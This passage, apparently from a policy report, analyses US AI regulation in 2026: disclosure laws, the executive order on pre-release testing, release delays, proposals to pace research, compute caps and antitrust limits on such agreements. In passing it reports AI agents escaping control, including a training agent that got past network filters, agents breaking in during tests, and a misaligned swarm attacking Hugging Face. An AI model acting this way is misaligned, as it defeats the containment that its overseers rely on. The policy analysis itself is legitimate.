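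Supporters of stronger rules can reasonably conclude that the state laws change little. MultiState notes that advocates sought independent audits in California and New York too, but didn't get them. An audit would make it harder for a company to publish a careful framework and then ignore it.

Opponents think the laws already require too much. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the RAISE Act among the worst state AI policies and complains of "mountains of paperwork". Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that the costs of such proposals far outweigh the local benefits. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Their criticism applies better to New York's early proposals than to the amended law, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies were already publishing most of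 these documents.

### How disclosure could slow the race

A published framework could slow a company by making the consequences of carelessness worse, even if the framework takes little work to write. The effect on the company's reputation is probably weak, because most customers will never read the framework, and those who do will mainly look for risks to themselves.

Disclosure could lead investors to slow a company down or speed it up. If they see a record of serious incidents, they might expect lawsuits or a ban and charge the company more for capital. But a report that a model can find thousands of security flaws also shows how capable the model is, and investors who believe the company is winning may give it more money to go faster.

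Lawsuits are a more promising route, at least under a negligence rule. If five developers promise a certain test in their published frameworks, a sixth will have trouble arguing that the test isn't standard practice. A company that skips a test promised in its own framework is in a worse position, because the victim can show a jury the promise. Audit reports could also help. This evidence doesn't matter much until somebody suffers harm and can sue, but the prospect of a lawsuit may persuade a company to finish its testing.

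Models of AI races differ on whether companies become safer when they know more about a rival's progress. Publishing a safety framework that describes procedures shouldn't have much effect either way, since it reveals little about who is ahead.

Disclosure can also lead to stricter rules, because officials who receive regular reports on internal models may discover a danger before the public does and act on it. Winter and Bullock consider this the best reason to require reporting, though opponents of regulation may see it as a reason to resist even a duty that costs companies little.

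### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later if necessary, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what risks such systems would bring, but their military uses would make some government oversight inevitable. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably regulate hastily and badly.

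They would spend almost any amount of public money on this preparation. They argue that so much is at stake that a measure could be justified even if it had a 95 per cent chance of being useless. But they do worry about slowing innovation, so they favour reporting duties, better whistleblower protection, government testing and definitions that officials can update. They would add audits later because audits are somewhat more burdensome.

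Their example of a light duty is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say about five companies would each have had to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. That leaves out the work of preparing the emails, although companies run most of the tests anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the rule but didn't object to the basic idea.

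If Winter and Bullock are right about the cost, these measures barely slow domestic companies, so the objection that a rival nation would gain from them fails. The case for them as a complete safety policy is weaker. A report doesn't make a model safe, and officials who receive a warning may lack the power or courage to act on it. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may no longer be enough if dangerous systems are imminent. They wrote in April 2026, five months before Amodei reported that AI systems had begun to help build their successors faster.

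A government worried about China still has reason to collect safety information in advance. If officials know which model is dangerous and what its developer has already tried, they may be able to suspend that model alone, rather than stopping several companies' research while they investigate, as they otherwise might.

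## Holding back releases while research continues

Disclosure laws can warn officials about a dangerous model, but they leave the launch date to the company. Several American proposals would give the government time to test a model before launch, and some would let it stop the launch. Most would still let the company use the model internally, including to build a better one. A release delay could therefore preserve the American lead over China while doing little about dangers inside the company.

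### From finished training to public release

After training a model, a company deploys it internally, which means its staff test the model and use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. Government testers may get access next, followed by selected outside organisations, often called trusted partners. The company then sells access to the public, usually with filters that block dangerous requests. It may also publish the model's weights, which it can't later withdraw.

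A delay before internal deployment slows research, because staff have to keep working with an older model. A delay after internal deployment affects only outsiders. If the company delays before giving partners access, they can't use the model to fix their own security flaws. If it gives partners access and delays only the wider release, they can start fixing those flaws before attackers can use the model.

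A government review delays a launch only if it takes longer than the testing the company would have done anyway. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch. Officials could have reviewed the model for 30 of those days without delaying the launch. A 60-day review that began when staff got the model would have delayed it by 18 days.

A fixed waiting period could also give companies less reason to skip tests. In the earlier two-company example, a company gained by skipping tests because it launched first. If every company has to wait 60 days after handing over a finished model, skipping six weeks of tests doesn't bring the launch forward, because the tests fit within the wait. The company would still save the cost of the tests, and one that needed four months of testing could still launch earlier by stopping after two.

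### The executive order

In *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Tom's Hardware reports that the three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's testing centre access to some models before public release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased models.

On 21 May 2026, President Trump abandoned an executive order he had been about to sign, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

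Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days for the model. The order states that this part doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

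Even a voluntary review may affect launch dates. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still secret on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. One detail emerged from a White House meeting where Trump's advisers told the companies that the government wouldn't test open-weight models for now, 高 (2026) writes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That exempts the only kind of release a developer can't reverse, and nearly all the Chinese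 models that Americans download.

The administration has also used stronger powers. In mid-June the Commerce Department issued an export control order that forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and officials approved each partner individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that companies can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime".

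These improvised orders may be harder on companies than a fixed 30-day wait, because companies can't plan for them. They are also easier to abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies that have fallen out with the administration. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

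### Bills that could stop a launch

The American AI Security Act, a proposed bill, would make review compulsory and give the NSA 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30 more. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before launch, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. This limits the delay to about two months, but a developer could release a dangerous model because an understaffed agency didn't finish its review in time.

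Developers would need another review after any "substantial modification". Depending on how regulators interpret that phrase, the rule could delay an update that fixes a safety problem. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying he wants America to "win the race the right way".

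In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a broader bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Thune said Congress could do this "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

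| Measure | Time for review | Can officials stop a launch? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Up to 30 days before partners get access | No | In force, with an unpublished framework |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Yes, if they meet the deadline | In House committees since November |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | None reported | Yes, subject to the courts | No published text, and no agreement |

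Neither bill is close to becoming law, and opponents blocked another Senate bill that would have given the government 45 days of access. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that in November Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress".

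Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Trump has said that existing powers are adequate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that Senator Maria Cantwell will chair the committee that oversees the Commerce Department. She wants independent audits before release, and these wouldn't depend on the NSA having enough staff.

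### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic wanted the partners to strengthen their defences before others could use it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

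That head start lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. ChinaTalk reports that one American think tank expects China to have one by February 2027, which would give defenders about ten months. If the Chinese developer published the weights, attackers could use that model instead, and holding back the American one would then protect few people.

In September, OpenAI restricted part of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI loses less business this way than by holding back the whole model, since most customers don't need help with hacking. But the restriction protects the public only if people can't get around the refusals.

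OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The main worry was what the model might do by itself, even at a trusted partner or inside OpenAI, whereas the main worry with Mythos Preview was what customers might do with it.

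### What a delay does to the lead

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that longer release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. If Chinese labs gain about six months by following American ones, and American labs hold each model back for six more months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from while American research continues. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own more safely than many people think, and may not need an agreement with China.

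The lead formula gives a more cautious estimate. Suppose the lead is seven months and half of China's progress depends on American work. For each delay, the table shows the largest true lead that could result and the lead that outsiders would calculate from release dates.

| Delay to each release | True lead, at most | Lead by release dates |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Two months | 8 months | 6 months |
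| Six months | 10 months | 4 months |

A 30-day review therefore hardly affects either lead. After a six-month delay, a government would need access to unreleased models to know where it really stood. It would also have to resist political pressure to rush their release when China appeared to be catching up on the leaderboards.

AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches something new. This suggests that Chinese labs time their work to American launches, but the pattern would look much the same if they worked independently and were some months behind.

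The period since April provides a rough test. If withholding Mythos Preview deprived Chinese labs of useful material, they should now be further behind in cybersecurity than in other fields. Tom's Hardware singles out cybersecurity as a weakness of recent Chinese models, but the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind on cyber tasks, which is no more than most estimates of China's overall lag. Tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation also make it hard to isolate the effect of withholding one model.

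The lead could also grow because a release delay doesn't stop American companies from using AI to speed up work on their next models. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that this practice may be widening the gap.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies also held models back for three to six months in 2023, while regulators wrote the generative AI rules and handled the first approvals. DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model in January 2025, so the wait evidently did no lasting damage to Chinese research. But Chinese developers were behind American ones and could keep learning from American models while they waited.

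### Lost sales and slower adoption

A company that delays a model loses only some of the sales the model would have made in those months, because its older models stay on the market. Suppose its revenue doubles every year and all the growth comes from better models. If it releases every model two months later, its revenue will run two months behind, which makes it about 11 per cent lower at any given time. A six-month delay would reduce revenue by 29 per cent. The loss would be smaller if some of the growth came from new customers discovering older models, and larger if a competitor didn't have to wait.

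Lower revenue could slow research and shorten the true lead. If the company cut its computing power by the same 29 per cent, the Institute for Progress's figures imply that its research would fall behind by about 1.6 months. If half of China's progress depends on American work, the true lead after a six-month delay would then be at most 9.2 months instead of 10. If only a fifth does, the lead would be about 6.9 months, slightly shorter than before the delay. Investors might cover some of the lost revenue, which would reduce these effects.

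ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese companies. A customer who can't get the newest Claude can keep using the previous one. According to Tom's Hardware, in late November nearly every leading American developer had a model ranked above the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index. Most customers who wanted quality therefore had little reason to switch.

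Customers who care more about price have already been switching to Chinese models. In April 2026, Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes their popularity to low prices and demand for capable open models. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its rankings probably overstate how much large companies with long contracts use Chinese models. But after a six-month delay, more customers might decide that a cheap model four months behind was good enough.

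When a customer downloads a Chinese model for free instead of paying for an American one, an American company loses revenue but no Chinese company gains it. Such downloads matter less to someone worried about which country can afford more research than to Leavy, who thinks a country can win by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. In his view, delaying American open-weight models would be the more serious mistake, and the White House framework does not apply to those models.

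A delay also hurts the people who would have used the model. A factory that could save money with a better model has to wait for it, and the country gets the economic benefit later even if no American company falls behind. Companies also learn less before release, because customers try things that testers never thought of, which reveals faults and produces examples that can help train the next model. Staff and trusted partners can provide some of that experience, but there are far fewer of them, and they may use the model differently.

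### What companies do with unreleased models

Release delays do little to prevent harm that begins inside a company. A later launch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins by Anthropic's agents, because these happened during tests.

Delaying releases does not give researchers much more time to make AI safe. New Jersey 101.5 reports that Amodei hoped slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. If companies delay releases but continue their research, they will reach those levels about as soon as they would have anyway, and everyone else will find out later. A delay could even speed up research, because a company with no new product to serve might use some of the spare chips for research.

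Longer delays also mean the public knows less about what AI can do. If companies already hold back their best models for two months, a further six would leave most journalists, voters and independent researchers judging AI by systems eight months out of date. Legislators might then write rules for those older systems. The gap would matter more if AI was helping to build its successors, because capabilities could change a great deal in eight months.

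Supporters of delays could reply that they address a different danger by keeping a powerful hacking tool away from criminals while defenders fix their systems, which was the purpose of restricting Mythos Preview. That is a good reason to delay a release for a few months, but it doesn't make the model safer for the company's own staff to use.

Outsiders can also monitor models before release. California already receives summaries of the risks from internal models, and Amodei has promised to give independent evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops at Anthropic. Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company could notice dangerous internal use long before a launch review. But the company could withdraw their access unless a law protected it, and the public would learn only what the evaluators were free to publish.

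Congress could regulate internal use directly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and Trahan's proposed audits would do this to some extent. Representative Ro Khanna plans a stricter bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring. Such a ban could slow American research substantially, so the objection that a rival nation would gain applies to it much more than to a launch review.

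ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on companies' computing power or on automated AI research. Under the formula, if half of China's progress depends on American work, a six-month release delay adds up to three months to a seven-month lead, and a six-month research slowdown subtracts three. Together, they could keep the true lead at seven months and give safety researchers six extra months, which a release delay alone would not provide. If only a fifth of China's progress depends on American work, the true lead would fall to 3.4 months. Even in the better case, the lead measured by release dates would shrink to one month, so customers would see American and Chinese models as nearly equal.

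## Agreements among domestic developers to slow research

Delaying a release gives safety researchers little extra time, because the company can keep building stronger models internally. To gain that time, developers would have to slow the research itself. Few will do so for long while their competitors continue, so most proposals involve an agreement or a law that binds them all.

### What an agreement could limit

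The simplest limit is on computing power. Developers could agree to use no more than a fixed amount for research and training, and use the rest to serve customers. Outsiders can count chips, so cheating is fairly hard to hide. But better software gets more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap would slow companies less than it seems to.

Developers could also restrict particular types of training. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate because it teaches models to carry out long tasks by themselves, and agents doing such tasks caused the worst incidents of 2026. However, a company that had to stop one type of training could use its chips for another.

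Limits on using AI to automate AI research target the feedback loop that worries Amodei most. Whether to impose them is now the biggest question in the pacing debate, according to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement*. Compliance is hard to verify because engineers use AI for almost everything and nobody has drawn a clear line between programming help and automated research.

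Finally, developers could agree on a checkpoint, a level of capability that no company may pass until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. A checkpoint stops the leader first, so the others can catch up. If everyone slows by the same proportion instead, the leader stays in front. Companies that are behind therefore have much more reason to accept a checkpoint.

### Amodei's proposal

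Amodei thinks the pauses people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling agents. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

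His September essay sets out three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of competition law.
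- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to cover the whole industry. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law would require developers to assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block models that failed independent tests, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor.

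Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

How much such a wait slows a company depends on how much each new model speeds up its research. Suppose a company trains four models a year and each makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. A 14-day wait then delays research by slightly more than two days per model, or about nine days a year. With a 90-day wait, researchers would almost always use the previous model, and progress would be about 17 per cent slower. If half of China's progress depends on American work, the longer wait would shorten the American lead by about a month each year, and the shorter wait by only a few days.

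### Who agreed to what

Other companies' support was broad but often vague. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman thought companies could begin pacing without a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI already writes a safety case, an explicit argument that it can proceed safely, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman had also told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, although Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies might struggle to agree.

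OpenAI's plans make its position harder to interpret. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published on 21 September, calls for common measurements and incident reporting but also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI wants people to remain part of the process, which is compatible with some limits on automation but probably not with strict ones. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, endorses limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but the company still considers it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

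According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but said research was unlikely to slow. He instead supported delaying releases, saying companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei, as Alberto reports, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing".

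Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump and Beijing rejected Amodei's plan, which Beijing called a "Cold War playbook".

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may do research, which may be why Meta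 and the White House could accept the accord.

Some critics don't want the companies to set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would have kept Anthropic in front. This is a good reason for someone else to write the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a mistake. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

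### Two kinds of free rider

Suppose five American developers agree to halve the computing power they use for research. One could cheat by not cutting back, or a sixth could refuse to sign. A Chinese developer outside the agreement could also use the slowdown to catch up.

Embedded evaluators help most with the problem of cheating, because each company can slow down with less fear if people it trusts would notice a competitor speeding up. Early evidence suggests that evaluators can measure how fast a company is progressing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A limit on the rate of progress would need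 an estimate like this, although a company and its evaluators could easily disagree about which tasks to count.

The evaluators may also see less than Amodei promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but finds that neither has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator without access to a company's most secret project can't rule out that the project is breaking the agreement.

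The government would have to deal with any domestic company that refuses to sign an agreement to slow research. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could already require American companies to pace frontier development, even with little time to set up the system. The requirement would bind Meta as well as Anthropic, and evaluators could check compliance at both.

An agreement among American developers doesn't cover Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Evaluators at Anthropic can't see what a laboratory in Beijing is training, and American law can't compel that laboratory to admit them. The American developers could therefore all keep to the agreement and still lose ground to a foreign company that doesn't slow its research.

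Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* makes an earlier proposal, in which a developer works out how fast it can safely advance and promises not to go faster unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception makes the promise easier to accept, but every company tends to think its competitors are less cautious. An agreement could replace that judgement with a numerical threshold, such as ending the limit if China's best models came within three months of the domestic developers' best.

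### What a lone pause costs

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 without an agreement. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

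OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent in a training run got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company also paused other training of its most capable models. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards. These delays set OpenAI back more than the two weeks in August did, but much of the setback came from models that misbehaved, and a company that ignored the problem might have lost more.

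Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that the delay is very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9 per cent that day. Investors may have been reacting to other things, but they evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

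One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, and outsiders can't tell. A pause in training also frees chips for customers, which can offset some of the lost progress. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

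A company that pauses alone hurts its own position more than its country's. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic stops for three months, OpenAI takes first place and the American lead falls by only two months, to five. If every American developer stops for three months, Anthropic keeps its place but the American lead falls to four. Both figures ignore what Chinese developers learn from American ones, which would make the national loss smaller. An agreement therefore removes the commercial reason not to slow down, but it increases the loss of national lead that Bessent and Trump worry about.

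### Forethought's case that America can afford it

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, argues that the US can slow frontier research without losing its main advantage over China, which is computing power. The US lead in models is a few months, but he thinks China would need years to match American chips. He imagines a cap on the computing power used for research, with companies still free to sell and use AI.

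He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore thinks that if both companies have equally capable models, the American company's research is only about 1.9 times faster, which fits a rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

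If an American developer cut its research computing to twice that of its Chinese counterpart, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast under the same rule. Parrack suggests that it could then use the freed computing for safety and security.

The 1.9 figure can't fully explain the current race, since American models haven't pulled steadily away from Chinese ones. Parrack's estimate is for "equally capable" developers, whereas a developer that is behind can copy the leader. The estimate is more useful for predicting what would happen if China drew level. The American developer would then no longer be the only one doing the pioneering work and could use its extra chips to pull ahead again, provided it still had them.

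Parrack's other main argument is that a steadier pace causes fewer setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A company that works at 85 per cent of full speed all year makes slightly more progress than one that works at full speed but loses two months to setbacks. Pacing could have this effect, but nobody has shown that slower research would have prevented OpenAI's failures. If pacing doesn't slow overall progress, developers will reach dangerous capabilities just as soon. They may be better prepared, but they won't have gained the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

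The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1 compares the top American developers with Chinese ones, while Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 compares the two countries. Leading companies may hold a larger share of the AI chips in the United States than in China.

That difference doesn't fully reconcile the estimates. If each leading American developer had only 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, America would need four or five times as many such companies for its total to be 16 times larger, and it doesn't have that many. At least one figure is probably wrong or covers different companies. Using the Institute's method of converting ratios into months, a ratio of 9 would give a lead of about ten months instead of 13, or about five after distillation. Parrack's more cautious ratio therefore leaves somewhat less room for pacing.

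### How long a cap could last

Suppose American developers limit their research computing to a fraction of what they would otherwise use. Under the square-root rule, a cap at one half reduces research speed to 71 per cent, and a cap at one quarter reduces it to 50 per cent. With *g* (the lead) and *f* (China's dependence on American work) as before, and *r* for the remaining research speed, the lead lasts for

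*g* / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)) months.

With a lead of seven months, the results are:

| Research computing allowed | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.2 | *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 24 months | 30 months | 48 months |
| One quarter | 14 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| One tenth | 10 months | 13 months | 20 months |

A gentle cap can last longer than a severe one before the lead is gone, but it provides no more total time for safety. If *f* is 0.5, every cap in the table delays American progress by a total of 14 months before China catches up. A 12-month delay would leave the United States with a one-month lead.

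This is a problem for Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing could gain a year or two without sacrificing the American lead. A two-year delay, the optimistic end of his range, would use up a 12-month lead even if *f* were 0.5. To have any lead left after that delay, the US would first need better defences and chip controls to extend it beyond 12 months.

The square-root rule may overstate how much of the lead would be lost, since it assumes that a cap keeps slowing research for as long as it lasts. The Institute for Progress's conversion implies that halving computing power sets a developer back by 3.25 months in total. If so, with *f* at 0.5, a seven-month lead would fall to about 5.4 months and stay there, but safety researchers would gain only 3.25 months.

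### Pooled chips, leaky controls and theft

China might progress faster if three Chinese developers of equal size pooled their computing power, or if export controls failed and let China double its total. The next table keeps *f* at 0.5 and applies the square-root rule to the half of China's progress that it makes on its own.

| What changes in China | Lead lasts without a cap | Lead lasts with a cap at one half |
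|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Indefinitely | 48 months |
| Computing power doubles | 34 months | 20 months |
| Three developers pool their chips | 19 months | 14 months |

If China pooled its chips, America would lose its lead even if its developers did not slow down, and a cap would make that happen about five months sooner. The American developers could respond by lifting the cap or pooling their own chips, though companies that distrust one another might find pooling harder than slowing down. These figures probably overstate how fast China would close the last few months of the gap, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. But they suggest that failed export controls would harm America more under a cap than without one, so supporters of a cap have a strong reason to want effective controls too.

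A rival government could end the lead in a day by stealing a developer's models. Parrack argues that this is a reason for pacing, because developers aren't on track to protect their models from a determined government and need time to improve their security. Anthropic gave the same reason for its six-week delay. The argument is persuasive if companies use the time that way, but a cap by itself doesn't improve security.

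Parrack argues that even if America lost its lead and Chinese models were equally good, America could still run about nine times as much AI as China. If China put half of its computing power into research and the American developers together matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much computing power left for other uses as China. If three American developers each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15. That would give the economy a great many AI workers, but it is less reassuring in cyber warfare, where an attacker may need to find only one flaw that all the defenders missed.

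Automated research could make all these estimates too optimistic. If research speed doubles each year, roughly in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, a three-month delay a year from now will lose as much progress as a six-month delay today. Pacing would then lose the most progress at the stage when Amodei thinks it is most necessary. A large stock of chips also becomes more valuable once AI does the research, because more chips can run more AI researchers. That favours America as long as the cap leaves it enough chips and no Chinese developer automates its research first.

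### A deal China might accept

A Chinese commitment to slow down would solve the foreign free-rider problem. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a commitment that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to drop that threat in exchange for both countries pacing their work.

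If China is seven months behind and expects to catch up, an agreement that holds both countries to the same speed makes it worse off. But if it expects new restrictions to push it 12 months behind, an agreement that keeps it seven months behind looks better than no agreement. The threat of restrictions has to be credible, and the existing chip controls have large gaps. China also has to believe that the United States will drop the threat if China agrees.

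Amodei's plan gives China little reason to slow down. He wants to cooperate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and according to thezvi he supports three further bills, including one on chip security. If the restrictions continue whatever China does, Washington can't offer to lift them in exchange for a slowdown.

A shared checkpoint would suit China better than equal speed limits. Chinese developers could keep going until they caught up with the Americans, and neither side could go further without agreed safeguards. But the United States would have to deliberately give up its lead in models, which is what people who make the rival-wins objection are trying to prevent. They could accept a checkpoint only if they thought, as Parrack does, that the advantage in chips matters more.

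## What competition law allows AI developers to agree

American developers would have to agree with one another on a shared checkpoint before they could keep to it, and their lawyers might advise against that. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry. But he argues that it is also the kind of cooperation most likely to break antitrust law, the American name for competition law.

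### Restraints of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A literal reading would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They would normally judge an agreement between two carmakers to design an engine together this way. Other agreements are illegal *per se*, so a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and restricting output as per se illegal.

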